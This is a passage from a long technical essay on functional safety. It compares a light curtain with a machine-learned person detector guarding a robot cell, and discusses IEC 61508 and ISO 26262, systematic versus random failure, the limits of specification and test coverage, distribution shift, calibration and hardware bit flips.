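- a defined configuration
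- traceable closure of issues
- the ability to be safely modified
- timeliness
- the ability to be assessed as compliant

More than 200 requirements in the standard together contribute to these properties, and what each property means depends on the stage of the work. For example, a specification is complete if it covers every safety need from the earlier stages, while testing is complete if it covers everything in the design. The 61508 Association points out that the properties can conflict, because extra code that guards against errors makes a program less simple.

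None of the 16 is a number. The evidence for predictability, for instance, is how people wrote and checked the program. An engineer can read the curtain's code and work out what it will do for any combination of beams and button presses, without knowing how often each combination will occur.

### When a failure rate carries over

Systematic failures can also make the hardware calculation wrong. An analyst who takes a failure rate from a handbook assumes, often on engineering judgement alone, that the new machine will operate under similar conditions to the parts in the handbook. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) gives two conditions for applying a probability model to a new use.

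Condition (A) is that no singular influence, meaning one that overwhelms all the others, invalidates the probability model. Probabilities work when many small influences combine, as in the throw of a die, where the symmetry of the six faces gives each a chance of one in six. If a piece of railway equipment is not isolated from the high voltage that powers the trains and cannot withstand it, the equipment will fail at once, and a failure rate from the laboratory is useless. Schäbe also counts a hacker's attack as a singular influence.

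Condition (B) is that the probability distribution stays the same. If a mechanical part carries a heavier load than it did in the laboratory, its failures still follow a probability distribution, but a different one. In the robot cell, an electrician who connected mains voltage to the curtain's 24-volt supply would violate (A), and a hotter factory hall would violate (B) by ageing the receivers faster.

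The two conditions may not be fundamentally different. If analysts knew how often electricians make that mistake, they could add it to the model as another event with a frequency, and (A) would become an extreme case of (B). The hacker is harder to model this way, because an attacker chooses the moment and the method, and past frequencies are a poor guide to either. The distinction is still useful to a designer, because an engineer can correct the failure rate when the load changes but can only deal with the high voltage by keeping it out.

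Schäbe uses burn-in and ageing to show how ordinary engineering measures keep a model's assumptions valid. The usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but real components fail more often when new, because of manufacturing defects, and again when old. In burn-in, the manufacturer runs new units before delivery so that the weak ones fail in the factory. If ten of the 10,000 invented curtains had a cracked solder joint that caused an undetected dangerous fault in the first week of use, the first year would have about 14 such faults instead of the calculated four. A week of burn-in would bring the number back to about four.

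Replacing components before they wear out avoids the failures at the other end of the curve. Schäbe finds that the standards treat both points unevenly. IEC 61508 requires burn-in at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and the automotive standard, ISO 26262, mentions it for its higher levels, but the European railway standards do not mention it. The railway and automotive standards he checked don't cover ageing, and rest on the unstated assumption that nobody keeps components too long.

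The experts who wrote the lists of measures drew on experience and wanted to make systematic failures rare enough to ignore compared with random ones. Many of the measures also help to preserve (A) and (B), though this was not their main purpose. Rules on electromagnetic interference, for example, keep out influences that were absent when the failure rates were measured. Nobody has worked out which measure protects which condition. Schäbe regards hazard analysis as the main tool for finding influences that could invalidate a model, and notes that standards differ widely in how thorough an analysis they require.

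He restricts his argument to hardware, but Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe two software cases that seem to fit. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. The operating records a customer receives will usually contain no examples of this mode. If the customer's own equipment sometimes sends that combination, the software will fail, even though its inputs otherwise match the records exactly. This is a small change in the distribution, as in (B). The other case is closer to (A). A developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

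### Whether the techniques deliver

Software that complies with the tables for a SIL 2 function has no demonstrated failure rate, although the function as a whole must meet one. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an oddity of the standard. Bishop sees "no technical basis for the linkage" between the recommended techniques and the rate that the SIL implies. If a process typically leaves 3 faults per 1,000 lines of code, a program of 1,000 lines would contain 3 faults and one of a million lines would contain 3,000, so the same techniques can't guarantee the same failure rate for both.

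Bishop tested the link on a real program of 200,000 lines whose developers had followed a SIL 1 process. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained at the start of final testing, which lasted 1,060 hours. He converted this estimate into a failure rate with a worst-case formula. If a program has N faults at the start of a test of length T, its failure rate afterwards is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. Testing will probably reveal a fault that often causes failures, and the developers will fix it. A fault that almost never causes a failure adds little to the failure rate. The worst kind is in between, and causes a failure on average once in the length of the test.

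With one or two dangerous faults, the formula gives at worst one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the formula was probably pessimistic. But even on an assumption that Bishop calls unjustifiable, the figure rises only to about 14,000 hours. The system was still safe enough, because other protections limited what a dangerous failure could do.

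The same formula suggests that good techniques could justify confidence that a program has no dangerous faults, and the failure rate would follow from that confidence. After 10,000 hours of testing, a SIL 1 program may contain at most 0.27 dangerous faults on average, which means there must be at least a 73% chance that it contains none. For SIL 4, the chance must be at least 99.97%.

Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, develop this into a defence of process evidence. Fault-free software never fails, so the probability that a program fails on a random demand is

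P(failure) = P(program has faults) × P(failure, given that it has faults).

Suppose assessors are 99% sure that a program is fault-free, and that it would fail on one demand in 1,000 if it had faults. Its probability of failure is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 per demand. A program known to fail on one demand in 100,000 has the same probability, but only about a 0.005% chance of completing a million demands without failing, compared with 99% for the first program. This is a good reason to spend effort on proof and review even when nobody can measure the resulting failure rate.

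The 99% is hard to justify. Daniels and Tudor point out that after nearly 30 years, and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B, the forerunner of DO-178C, failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this record is extraordinarily impressive, but observe that Daniels and Tudor are now making a vague statistical argument themselves. To support it, they would have to show how many systems achieved the target and that the standard was the reason.

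The count also leaves out mistakes in the requirements, which IEC 61508 treats as causes of systematic failure. Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that ran off the runway in Warsaw in 1993. The software correctly delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight, and the delay contributed to the accident.

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway doubt that a good safety record can show whether a standard works, because careful developers might produce safe software with or without one, and many systems have not run long enough to reveal very rare failures. In *Software Safety*, McDermid asks whether there is any evidence that risk varies with the level of rigour. Schäbe finds no proof that the measures for any given SIL are sufficient, and says it seems impossible to calculate how far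 systematic failures might shift a computed probability. He still recommends following the measures in the meantime.

That advice is reasonable for the light curtain, whose program is small and resembles many that have worked well, but it is weaker for the camera. Graydon and Holloway warn that a standard may work better for past systems than for new ones with more complex functions or more autonomy.

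## What an assessor loses when there are no explicit rules

An assessor cannot measure a new program's failure rate well enough, so the assessment relies on how people specified, wrote and tested the program. The light curtain's maker can supply a complete specification, a record linking each requirement to code, a review of that code, a measure of how much of it the tests ran, and an analysis of what each later change affects. The maker of the camera's person detector can supply the same kinds of documents, but most of them will give much weaker evidence.

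### Specifying a person

The rule for the curtain's logic could read: "When an object blocks any beam, switch the output off within 20 milliseconds, and keep it off until all beams are clear and someone presses restart." With 16 beams, one button and an output that was previously on or off, there are 262,144 combinations. The rule determines the right output for each one, so an assessor can work out what should happen without running the program.

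The matching requirement for the camera is to detect every person on the floor. Everyone at the plant understands it, but it doesn't specify which images contain a person. Even for small grey-scale images, 640 by 480 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has about 740,000 digits.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) note that the carmakers' standard is based on the assumption that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely and then check each stage of the design against the specification. Building on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they argue that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". A car has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", and there is evidence that such categories can be only partly defined by rules and that examples are needed for the rest.

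*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows how far rules can go in identifying a pedestrian. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, connected in the usual way, is very probably a pedestrian. But this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden. The rule that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall excludes lamp posts but not pallets. The rule about limbs also relies on words like "leg" and "torso", which are just as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

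Salay and Czarnecki also reject using the detector's 100,000 labelled training images as its specification. A training set is always incomplete, nothing guarantees that it represents what the detector will encounter, and it may contain few dangerous situations because they are rare. A specification is valuable because it covers inputs that nobody has tried, but a labelled image gives the answer only for that image. For any other image, the assessor has to assume that the network will extend the examples sensibly. The National Academies call this an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get a response between theirs, and add that some learning algorithms have difficulty achieving this.

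A network's good results on its training images don't help the assessor. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on those images, so checking them afterwards mostly confirms that the training program ran properly.

Later researchers have tried to write down as much of the requirement as possible. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides it into a concept specification and a performance specification. The concept specification lists what the system must recognise and what might make this harder, including pose, clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. The performance specification sets the detection range, timing and permitted uncertainty for each scenario. For the robot cell, the concept specification would list "crouching" and "grey overalls", and an assessor could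 check whether the training images include them.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, gives an example of a performance specification. The recogniser must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. If the robot cell's detector missed 7% of entries and people entered twice an hour, it would miss somebody about every seven hours. The limit also doesn't restrict which people are missed, so a detector could find everyone in a yellow vest, miss everyone in grey overalls, and still comply if grey overalls were rare enough. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that such high-level metrics are "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

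Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, came closer to a rule that a computer can check. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the component's decision either. To find out how much change people tolerate, they asked about 2,000 participants to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, such as by adding frost, blur or noise. They measured the visible damage on a scale from 0 to 1. For frost, the resulting requirement is that accuracy must not drop while the damage is at most 0.84. They then checked 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had not detected.

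This is progress, because an assessor can check the requirement and get a yes or no answer. But the requirement compares altered images with the originals, so a detector that misses the crouching worker in both a clear image and a frosty one can still meet it.

Salay and Czarnecki recommend that engineers first ask whether they need a learned component at all. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, and programmers can implement it with radar or laser sensors. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a system that stops for obstacles protects pedestrians. The light curtain works on the same principle, so it also stops the robot for pallets.

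### Tracing, reading and covering the code

The curtain's maker can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to the requirement it serves. This reveals any requirement that was never implemented and any code that may do something nobody asked for.

The requirement to find crouching people can't be traced to particular weights in the detector, because each answer depends on a huge number of weights and each weight contributes to many answers. The maker can link the requirement to, say, 3,000 training images of crouching people, but this only shows what went into the training. As Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki note, engineers can still trace "identify pedestrians" back to a hazard and check the images against written data requirements. They can't trace how the data led to the network's behaviour.

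Reading the code fails for a similar reason. A reviewer could notice the restart bug by reading the curtain's program, but a reviewer of the detector has only a file of numbers to read. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. If a programmer had written that as a rule, a colleague would probably have objected on first reading it.

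Some tools highlight the parts of an image that affected an answer most. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, rated four explanation methods on whether they could help assessors write requirements, check that the implementation matches them, and verify a program based on its internal structure. Several methods helped partly with one or more of these tasks, but none was fully adequate for any. Other tools explain an answer in sentences. Salay and Czarnecki warn that if such a tool has learned how a person might justify the answer, its explanation may have little to do with the network's calculation and is no use as safety evidence.

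Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much is lost overall by calculating what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would still apply, counting highly recommended methods double.

| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

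The person detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation, so by the same count it can keep at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods. These percentages depend on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of what applies, and they don't measure how many faults each method finds. Similarly, in the earlier paper, about 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to learned components at all. One is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which is meaningless for a table of weights.

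The assessor therefore has to rely more on testing, but the usual measure of how thorough the tests are no longer works. That measure, structural coverage, is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. If the tests of the curtain never ran the lines that handle a restart, the assessor knows to ask for a test of a restart. The detector's program consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and nearly all of them run when it processes a single picture of an empty floor. Coverage can therefore be close to 100% before the detector has been tested on a picture of a person.

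An assessor who instead counted the network's internal switches, the places where it replaces a negative sum with zero, would face about 10³⁰¹ possible on-off combinations for just 1,000 switches. Nobody can say which of those combinations matter for crouching workers.

Salay and colleagues suggest measuring how well the data cover the possible situations. The maker could list ten attributes, such as posture, clothing and lighting, with five values each. That gives almost 10 million combinations, too many to photograph, so engineers would have to choose among them. The list also contains only attributes that somebody thought of. If nobody considered floor colour, data that covered the whole list could still leave out grey overalls on a grey floor.

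### After a change

Suppose the curtain's maker corrects the restart bug by changing five lines. An impact analysis traces the variables in those lines to every other part of the program that uses them. If the code that tests the emitters shares nothing with the changed lines, the earlier evidence for it is still valid.

To correct the detector, its maker might add 500 pictures of crouching workers in grey and retrain the network, which can change every weight. The new version may find the crouching worker but miss a man carrying a ladder whom the old version found, and nobody could discover this by analysing the 500 pictures. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. An engineer in the 2023 interviews warned that a small inaccuracy in a learned component can lead to "complete degradation of the entire system".

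Even retraining on the same images may produce a different network. Salay and colleagues explain that training usually searches for a good set of weights by making small local improvements, and that there are many good sets. Two networks can behave alike overall but have very different weights, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier assessment.

The order of the training images can also affect a network's decisions. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, cites work by Ross Anderson's group on networks where it did. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) reports no such effect in a network that recognises digits. The two results are compatible, but the digit result is little help to someone assessing a person detector, who needs to know whether order affects the network in the cell.

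Leaving the network unchanged isn't always possible either. The National Academies describe many applications as open worlds, where new kinds of objects keep appearing, and consider regular retraining necessary there. The robot cell is more controlled than a public road, but it will still get new uniforms, pallets and lamps.

### Randomness is mostly the wrong diagnosis

A neural network is a fixed calculation once engineers freeze its weights, although people often blame these difficulties on randomness. According to Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a trained model that doesn't keep learning in use always gives the same response to the same input, whether the response is right or wrong. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* tested this by presenting one image to its digit network 10,000 times, and the result was the same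 every time. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) calls machine learning "fundamentally stochastic in nature", but its example of unpredictable computing comes from training, when the PyTorch software library determines how to run the code as it goes along.

The detector may seem random to a supervisor watching the robot cell. A worker stands still, but the score on the screen moves between 0.48 and 0.52, so the detector finds him in one image and misses him in the next. The score changes because electrical noise in the sensor or a flickering lamp makes the images slightly different. If an engineer replays the recording, each image gets exactly the same score as before.

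An engineer can reproduce the detector's failure at will, just like the restart bug, but learns less from it. The engineer can work out from the faulty line of code which other combinations of inputs will fail, whereas the image of the crouching worker shows only that the detector fails on that image. Somebody has to test whether it would also miss him in blue overalls, or half a metre to the left, because nobody knows how the network generalises. Making the calculation more repeatable would not change that.

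The output of language models, the programs behind chatbots, varies from run to run. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally choose each token by a weighted random draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found low consistency when small models answered the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly. It explains that a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model should in theory always produce the most likely token.

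In practice the answers can still differ, because computers round numbers. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. This makes answers differ only if the order of the additions changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process several users' requests together as a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. Even when the calculation is deterministic for any given batch, a user's answer then depends on which other requests arrive at the same time.

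In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities a model gives to tokens vary from run to run. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion weights on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, and processed each test question together with 1 to 15 others. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, and those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The variation was similar in all four models. Each model ran on a single chip, and Fu and colleagues expect more variation when a model is spread over several.

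Engineers can remove this variation. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), specially written code has produced bit-identical outputs regardless of what else was in the batch, though with some drawbacks. A person detector that has its own computer and processes one image at a time has no other images in its batch. If the plant sent its images to a shared server, a score close to the threshold might fall on either side of it. The crouching worker's score would stay at about 0.2 in both cases, and the robot would keep moving.

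### Systematic or random

Under IEC 61508, every failure that doesn't come from physical degradation is systematic, so the failure to detect the worker seems to be systematic too. Engineers still argue about this because the classification determines what evidence an assessor may accept.

In a 2019 mailing-list discussion, Bruce Hunter wrote that machine-learning failures resemble systematic ones because they follow deterministically from the learning process, the environment and the data. He still thought it too early to treat them as just another kind of software failure. In his reply, *Failure Modes in ML*, Ladkin (2019) asked whether the link between cause and failure is really deterministic. Networks perform trillions of calculations with rounded numbers, and he doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors.

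On a fixed computer with a frozen network, the rounding errors normally repeat, so they don't make the failure random. But Ladkin's doubt does point to a real weakness in calling the failure systematic. The definition requires "a certain cause", and for the restart bug that cause is a line of code. For the missed worker, an engineer can only guess that the training data had too few pictures of crouching people, add some, retrain and test again. If the new version detects him, the guess may have been right, or retraining may have produced a different set of weights that happens to detect him.

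An assessor who calls the failure systematic cannot put a failure rate for it into the SIL calculation and has to judge the development methods instead. By Salay and Czarnecki's count, many of the listed methods don't apply, so the assessor needs other methods and a reason to believe they work. The assessor can't give credit for a second camera with the same network as protection against this failure, because both copies of the network have the same weakness. Fixing each newly discovered miss means changing the design, which invalidates earlier evidence.

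An assessor who treats the failure as random can count misses and use a rate. Morikawa and Matsubara do something similar in one of their design concepts, which uses three or more differently built networks and treats a wrong output like a component failure. They believe, however, that current functional safety standards don't allow requirements with an explicit probability of failure. If three detectors each missed 7% of people independently, all three would miss the same person about once in 2,900 times. An engineer in the 2023 interviews reasoned the same way, saying it was "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian".

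That depends on the three detectors failing independently, which is as doubtful here as it was for two light curtains on one power supply. If none of the three training sets contained many crouching workers, all three detectors may well miss the same worker. An assessor who accepts a rate must also accept that it applies only to one plant and one version of the network.

Pai's definition of failure probability shows why both labels seem plausible:

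P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that the input occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the network gives a wrong answer to it and 0 if the answer is right. The value of 1(x) is fixed once training ends, so the only randomness is in which inputs occur.

In a hypothetical case, the detector misses only crouching workers in grey, who make up 1 in 5,000 entries, and workers hidden behind a sheet of plywood, who make up 1 in 20,000. It therefore misses 1 entry in 4,000. At two entries an hour, that is one miss every 2,000 hours, more than 2,000 times the rate the plant can tolerate. If the plant then issues grey overalls to everyone and crouching workers in grey become ten times as common, the detector misses workers about eight times as often, even though the network has not changed.

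For a real detector, nobody can list the inputs on which it fails. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki rightly argue that learned components have no new failure modes, because most software failures also consist of a wrong output for some input. But a failure analysis whose only entry is "misses a person" doesn't show when this happens, so the designer can't tell what to guard against.

Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a numerical target and a level of development rigour for learned components. This is the most demanding option for the assessor, but also the most reasonable. An assessor can learn little from a measured rate about conditions that were absent during the measurement, and can't tell from good development methods how often the detector misses people.

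### When nothing has failed

Both labels assume that a failure has occurred. But according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), experts revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 recognised that a device's limitations could violate a safety goal without any failure in the vehicle. ISO 26262 deals with failures and their consequences, so a separate standard, now ISO 21448, covers these limitations.

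The standard's term for such a limitation is functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing is broken. On this view, the detector that misses the crouching worker has an insufficiency rather than a fault, so the assessor does not need to look for a fault among the weights. The assessor instead asks which conditions expose the weakness, such as grey clothing on a grey floor, and how likely they are.

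Ladkin's 2024 paper describes an example from March 2018, when an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had registered her and the system had interpreted her as an obstacle, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting during the five seconds before the collision. The car braked only in the last fraction of a second. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed.

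Disabling those brakes was a decision about the whole system, and no study of the learned component would have revealed it. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had long argued that accidents often happen this way. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she objects to the idea that safety mainly means preventing component failures. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The legs probably jolted as they unfolded, causing the touchdown sensors to give a brief signal, which the software treated as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Such signals were normal for the sensors, and the software met its written requirements.

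Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Accidents happen when a controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one, when several controllers work against each other, or when a controller's model of the situation no longer matches reality.

Her objection applies to the light curtain as much as to the camera. Suppose the plant's staff get tired of stopping the robot for every pallet and add a rule that makes the system ignore the curtain for ten seconds whenever a pallet arrives. A worker walks in behind a pallet during those ten seconds, and the arm hits him. The beams, the relays and the program all worked as specified. The table of hardware failures has no row for this accident, and the specification is complete, since it defines an output for every input, but the output it defines for this case is wrong.

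Failure analysis was therefore already incomplete for systems with explicit rules. But anyone who reads the ten-second rule can ask what happens if somebody follows the pallet in, and find the danger before an accident. The trained detector may contain a similar gap, but it has no written rule that would prompt anyone to ask.

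## How learned components fail in tests and in use

Nobody can tell where a person detector will fail by reading its weights, so engineers test it. They photograph scenes at night, shift an image by a few pixels or flip a bit in the computer's memory, and compare the detector's output with and without each change. They can then compare the results with what they know about how a limit switch fails, what effect each failure has and how often it occurs.

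### Conditions outside the training data

Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, points out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the inputs in use fall mostly where there was little training data, the error can be arbitrarily large.

Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift. According to the National Academies, the training data may leave out part of the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work), or may come from a simulation that differs from reality. Situations can also change after training, so that a rare case becomes common, as when a plant issues grey overalls to everyone.

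In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, an early landmark benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) used real weather instead in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*. They trained five detectors on 12,424 pictures taken from cars on clear days, then tested them without further training on 3,134 pictures taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table shows how well YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five, detected people.

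| Condition | People it found | "Person" boxes that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 55% | 75% |
| Snow | 47% | 81% |
| Fog | 45% | 72% |
| Rain | 42% | 72% |
| Night | 36% | 74% |

The detector missed 64% of people at night, compared with 45% on a clear day, but the boxes it drew were about as reliable in both conditions. Someone watching only the boxes on a screen would therefore notice little wrong. Missing people is the dangerous kind of failure for a guard. A light curtain, by contrast, works the same in the dark because it supplies its own infrared light.

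The figures don't apply to a robot cell, since street scenes probably contain many people who are far away or half hidden. Other results depend on small samples. YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91% at night, but the night pictures contained only 22 trucks. The daytime and bad-weather pictures come from different collections, and the second collection had no clear-weather pictures to use as a control. All five detectors scored better on buses in fog than in clear weather, so something other than the weather must also have differed.

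Even so, the study shows that one frozen network's miss rate can vary widely between conditions, in ways that are hard to predict. Fog barely changed the average score across all four kinds of object, while darkness cut it by 50 to 63%. Differences in city, viewpoint, crowding and how much of a person is hidden can also reduce a pedestrian detector's accuracy, according to *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026). A camera above a robot cell looks down on people's heads, so a network trained on street photographs would be used with a different viewpoint from the start.

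Other people's behaviour can also shift. Dietterich describes a test called AdvSim, in which a program altered the paths of nearby vehicles in recorded traffic to cause as much trouble as possible for a simulated self-driving car. Collisions rose by 376%. After engineers retrained the system on the difficult cases as well, it still collided in 17.7% of them. Dietterich notes that ordinary traffic would produce far fewer collisions, because the program was designed to find the worst cases.

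These results are partly encouraging, because the detectors got worse gradually and none stopped working. Averaged over all four kinds of object and all four conditions, Faster R-CNN kept the most of its clear-weather score, at 80%, and DETR kept the least, at 69%. YOLO11m lost nothing on cars in snow. However, Mahin and colleagues compared learned detectors only with each other, so their results can't show whether a detector with hand-written rules would have done better or worse. The decline is also gradual only on average, since a detector either finds or misses a particular worker who walks in at night.

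Retraining a detector for bad weather often helps. But *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such methods address only one particular shift in conditions, and that researchers usually report an average score rather than the result at the threshold the detector uses. Real test images are also scarce, and one fog collection has only 101.

### A shift of a few pixels

If a worker in the robot cell moves three centimetres to the left, he might move six pixels in the camera's image. Ideally, this shift would not change the detector's output.

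Azulay and Weiss (2019) is an early study of why networks handle small changes to an image badly. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, attribute the problem partly to the way many networks shrink an image between layers. Suppose a layer keeps one value out of every two. If the picture moves by one pixel, the layer keeps the other half of the values, and a thin edge may produce quite different input for the rest of the network. If the picture moves by two pixels, the layer keeps the same values as before, shifted by one position. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks when the shift is a multiple of the spacing between kept values and drops in between.

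Michaeli and Soudry measured how small shifts in a picture's position affect a network that sorts photographs into categories. The network classified 82.0% of the unshifted test pictures correctly. The researchers then moved each picture by up to six pixels in every direction, which gives 169 positions, and counted it as correct only if the network was right at all of them. The score fell to 70.9%, so for about one picture in nine, the network was right in the original position but wrong somewhere within six pixels of it.

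The researchers also redesigned the network to filter out the detail that shrinking would garble. The new version scored 81.8% normally and 81.3% in the worst position, although it took 487 hours to train instead of 69. They had found a failure mode, explained it and nearly removed it, much as a circuit designer would. The tests were easier than real use in one way, because pixels that left the picture on one side came back on the other, which doesn't happen with a real camera. With more realistic shifts, the new version still did better than the others, but it wasn't perfect.

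Other small changes still cause problems, even for much larger networks. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large general-purpose networks from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday edits, such as compressing a picture or changing its brightness. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs use. The networks were generally not robust to the edits, and the programs that relied on them lost accuracy. Further training made the networks more robust.

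Since 2014, researchers have known that an attacker can make a network give a wrong answer by changing an image in ways too small for the human eye to see. The National Academies report that on an established benchmark for such attacks, the best networks have not got much beyond 70% accuracy. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) treats these attacks as a matter of security, not safety, which is reasonable for a fenced robot cell where nobody wants to deceive the camera. But the attacks show that a small change in the image can cause a large change in the output. An engineer can state how much of a light curtain's beam an object has to block before the output switches off, but nobody can state a comparable limit for a learned detector.

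### High scores for wrong answers

A detector's mistakes would be much easier to manage if they had low scores, because the robot could slow down whenever a score was low. This requires the scores to be calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues proposed a simple correction that rescales a network's confidence scores after training. But the correction relies on sample data that resembles the data in use, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that calibration often fails when conditions change, with scores too high for wrong answers or too low for right ones. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that three-dimensional object detectors were overconfident before correction even under familiar conditions, and that combining several networks did not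 eliminate the overconfidence.

Mahin and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between a detector's confidence scores and the share of its boxes that were correct. For DETR the gap was 44 percentage points on clear days and 58 at night. For Faster R-CNN it was 20 points on clear days and 28 in rain. The three YOLO detectors had gaps of at most about 2 points in any weather, so learned detectors need not be poorly calibrated.

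The measure covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so a small gap doesn't show that the detector finds most people. At night, YOLO11m's gap was 1.4 points, smaller than by day, but it missed 64% of the people. Correcting the scores can't help with people the detector hasn't boxed.

The detector did give the worker in grey overalls a score of 0.2, so his case is slightly different. If the scores were well calibrated, one in five boxes with that score would contain a person. The plant could then stop the robot for every such box, but four out of five stops would be unnecessary, and many plants would soon raise the threshold again.

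Conventional monitoring doesn't catch a network's confident wrong answers either. Mohseni and colleagues explain that monitors for ordinary software follow rules for recognising events such as a hardware error, a crash or a departure from the intended operating conditions. A confident wrong answer doesn't crash the software, and it has the correct format.

### One flipped bit

Hardware faults inside a network are easier to study because researchers can create them deliberately and count the results. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can change a 0 in memory to a 1, or the reverse. This can corrupt a weight or an intermediate value that the network calculates for each picture.

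The effect of a flipped bit in a stored weight depends mostly on which bit it is. A common format stores each number in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's rough size) and 23 for the digits. If the last digit bit flips in a weight of 0.01, the weight changes by less than one part in ten million. If the top exponent bit flips, the weight becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶ and can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

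In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into the weights and another 50,000 into the intermediate values of three kinds of object detector, using 1,000 images from each test dataset. Most flips had no noticeable effect. Flips silently changed which objects the detector found in 1.5 to 4.2% of cases when they were in the weights, and in 0.4 to 1.8% when they were in the intermediate values. Flips in the bits that store a number's digits (the mantissa) had no relevant effect.

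When a bit flip did affect the output, the effect was often large and depended on the type of network. After a harmful flip in a weight, the detector YOLOv3 lost more than a fifth of its correct boxes on average and added between 59 and 198 false ones per picture. Faster R-CNN added no false boxes but lost 10 to 30% of the correct ones. In the robot cell, many false detections of people would stop the arm, so the YOLOv3 failure would usually be safe. The Faster R-CNN failure could cause the system to miss a worker and leave the arm moving. An analyst therefore couldn't label "bit flip in a weight" as safe or dangerous without knowing which network the weight belonged to.

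Checking for invalid numbers, such as the "infinity" that a computer records when a result is too large to store, finds very few of the faults. Flips in weights produced invalid numbers in at most about 0.1% of cases, and flips in intermediate values did so in at most about 0.9%. A weight of 3.4 × 10³⁶ is absurdly large, but it is a valid number, and the detector still produces a valid list of boxes.

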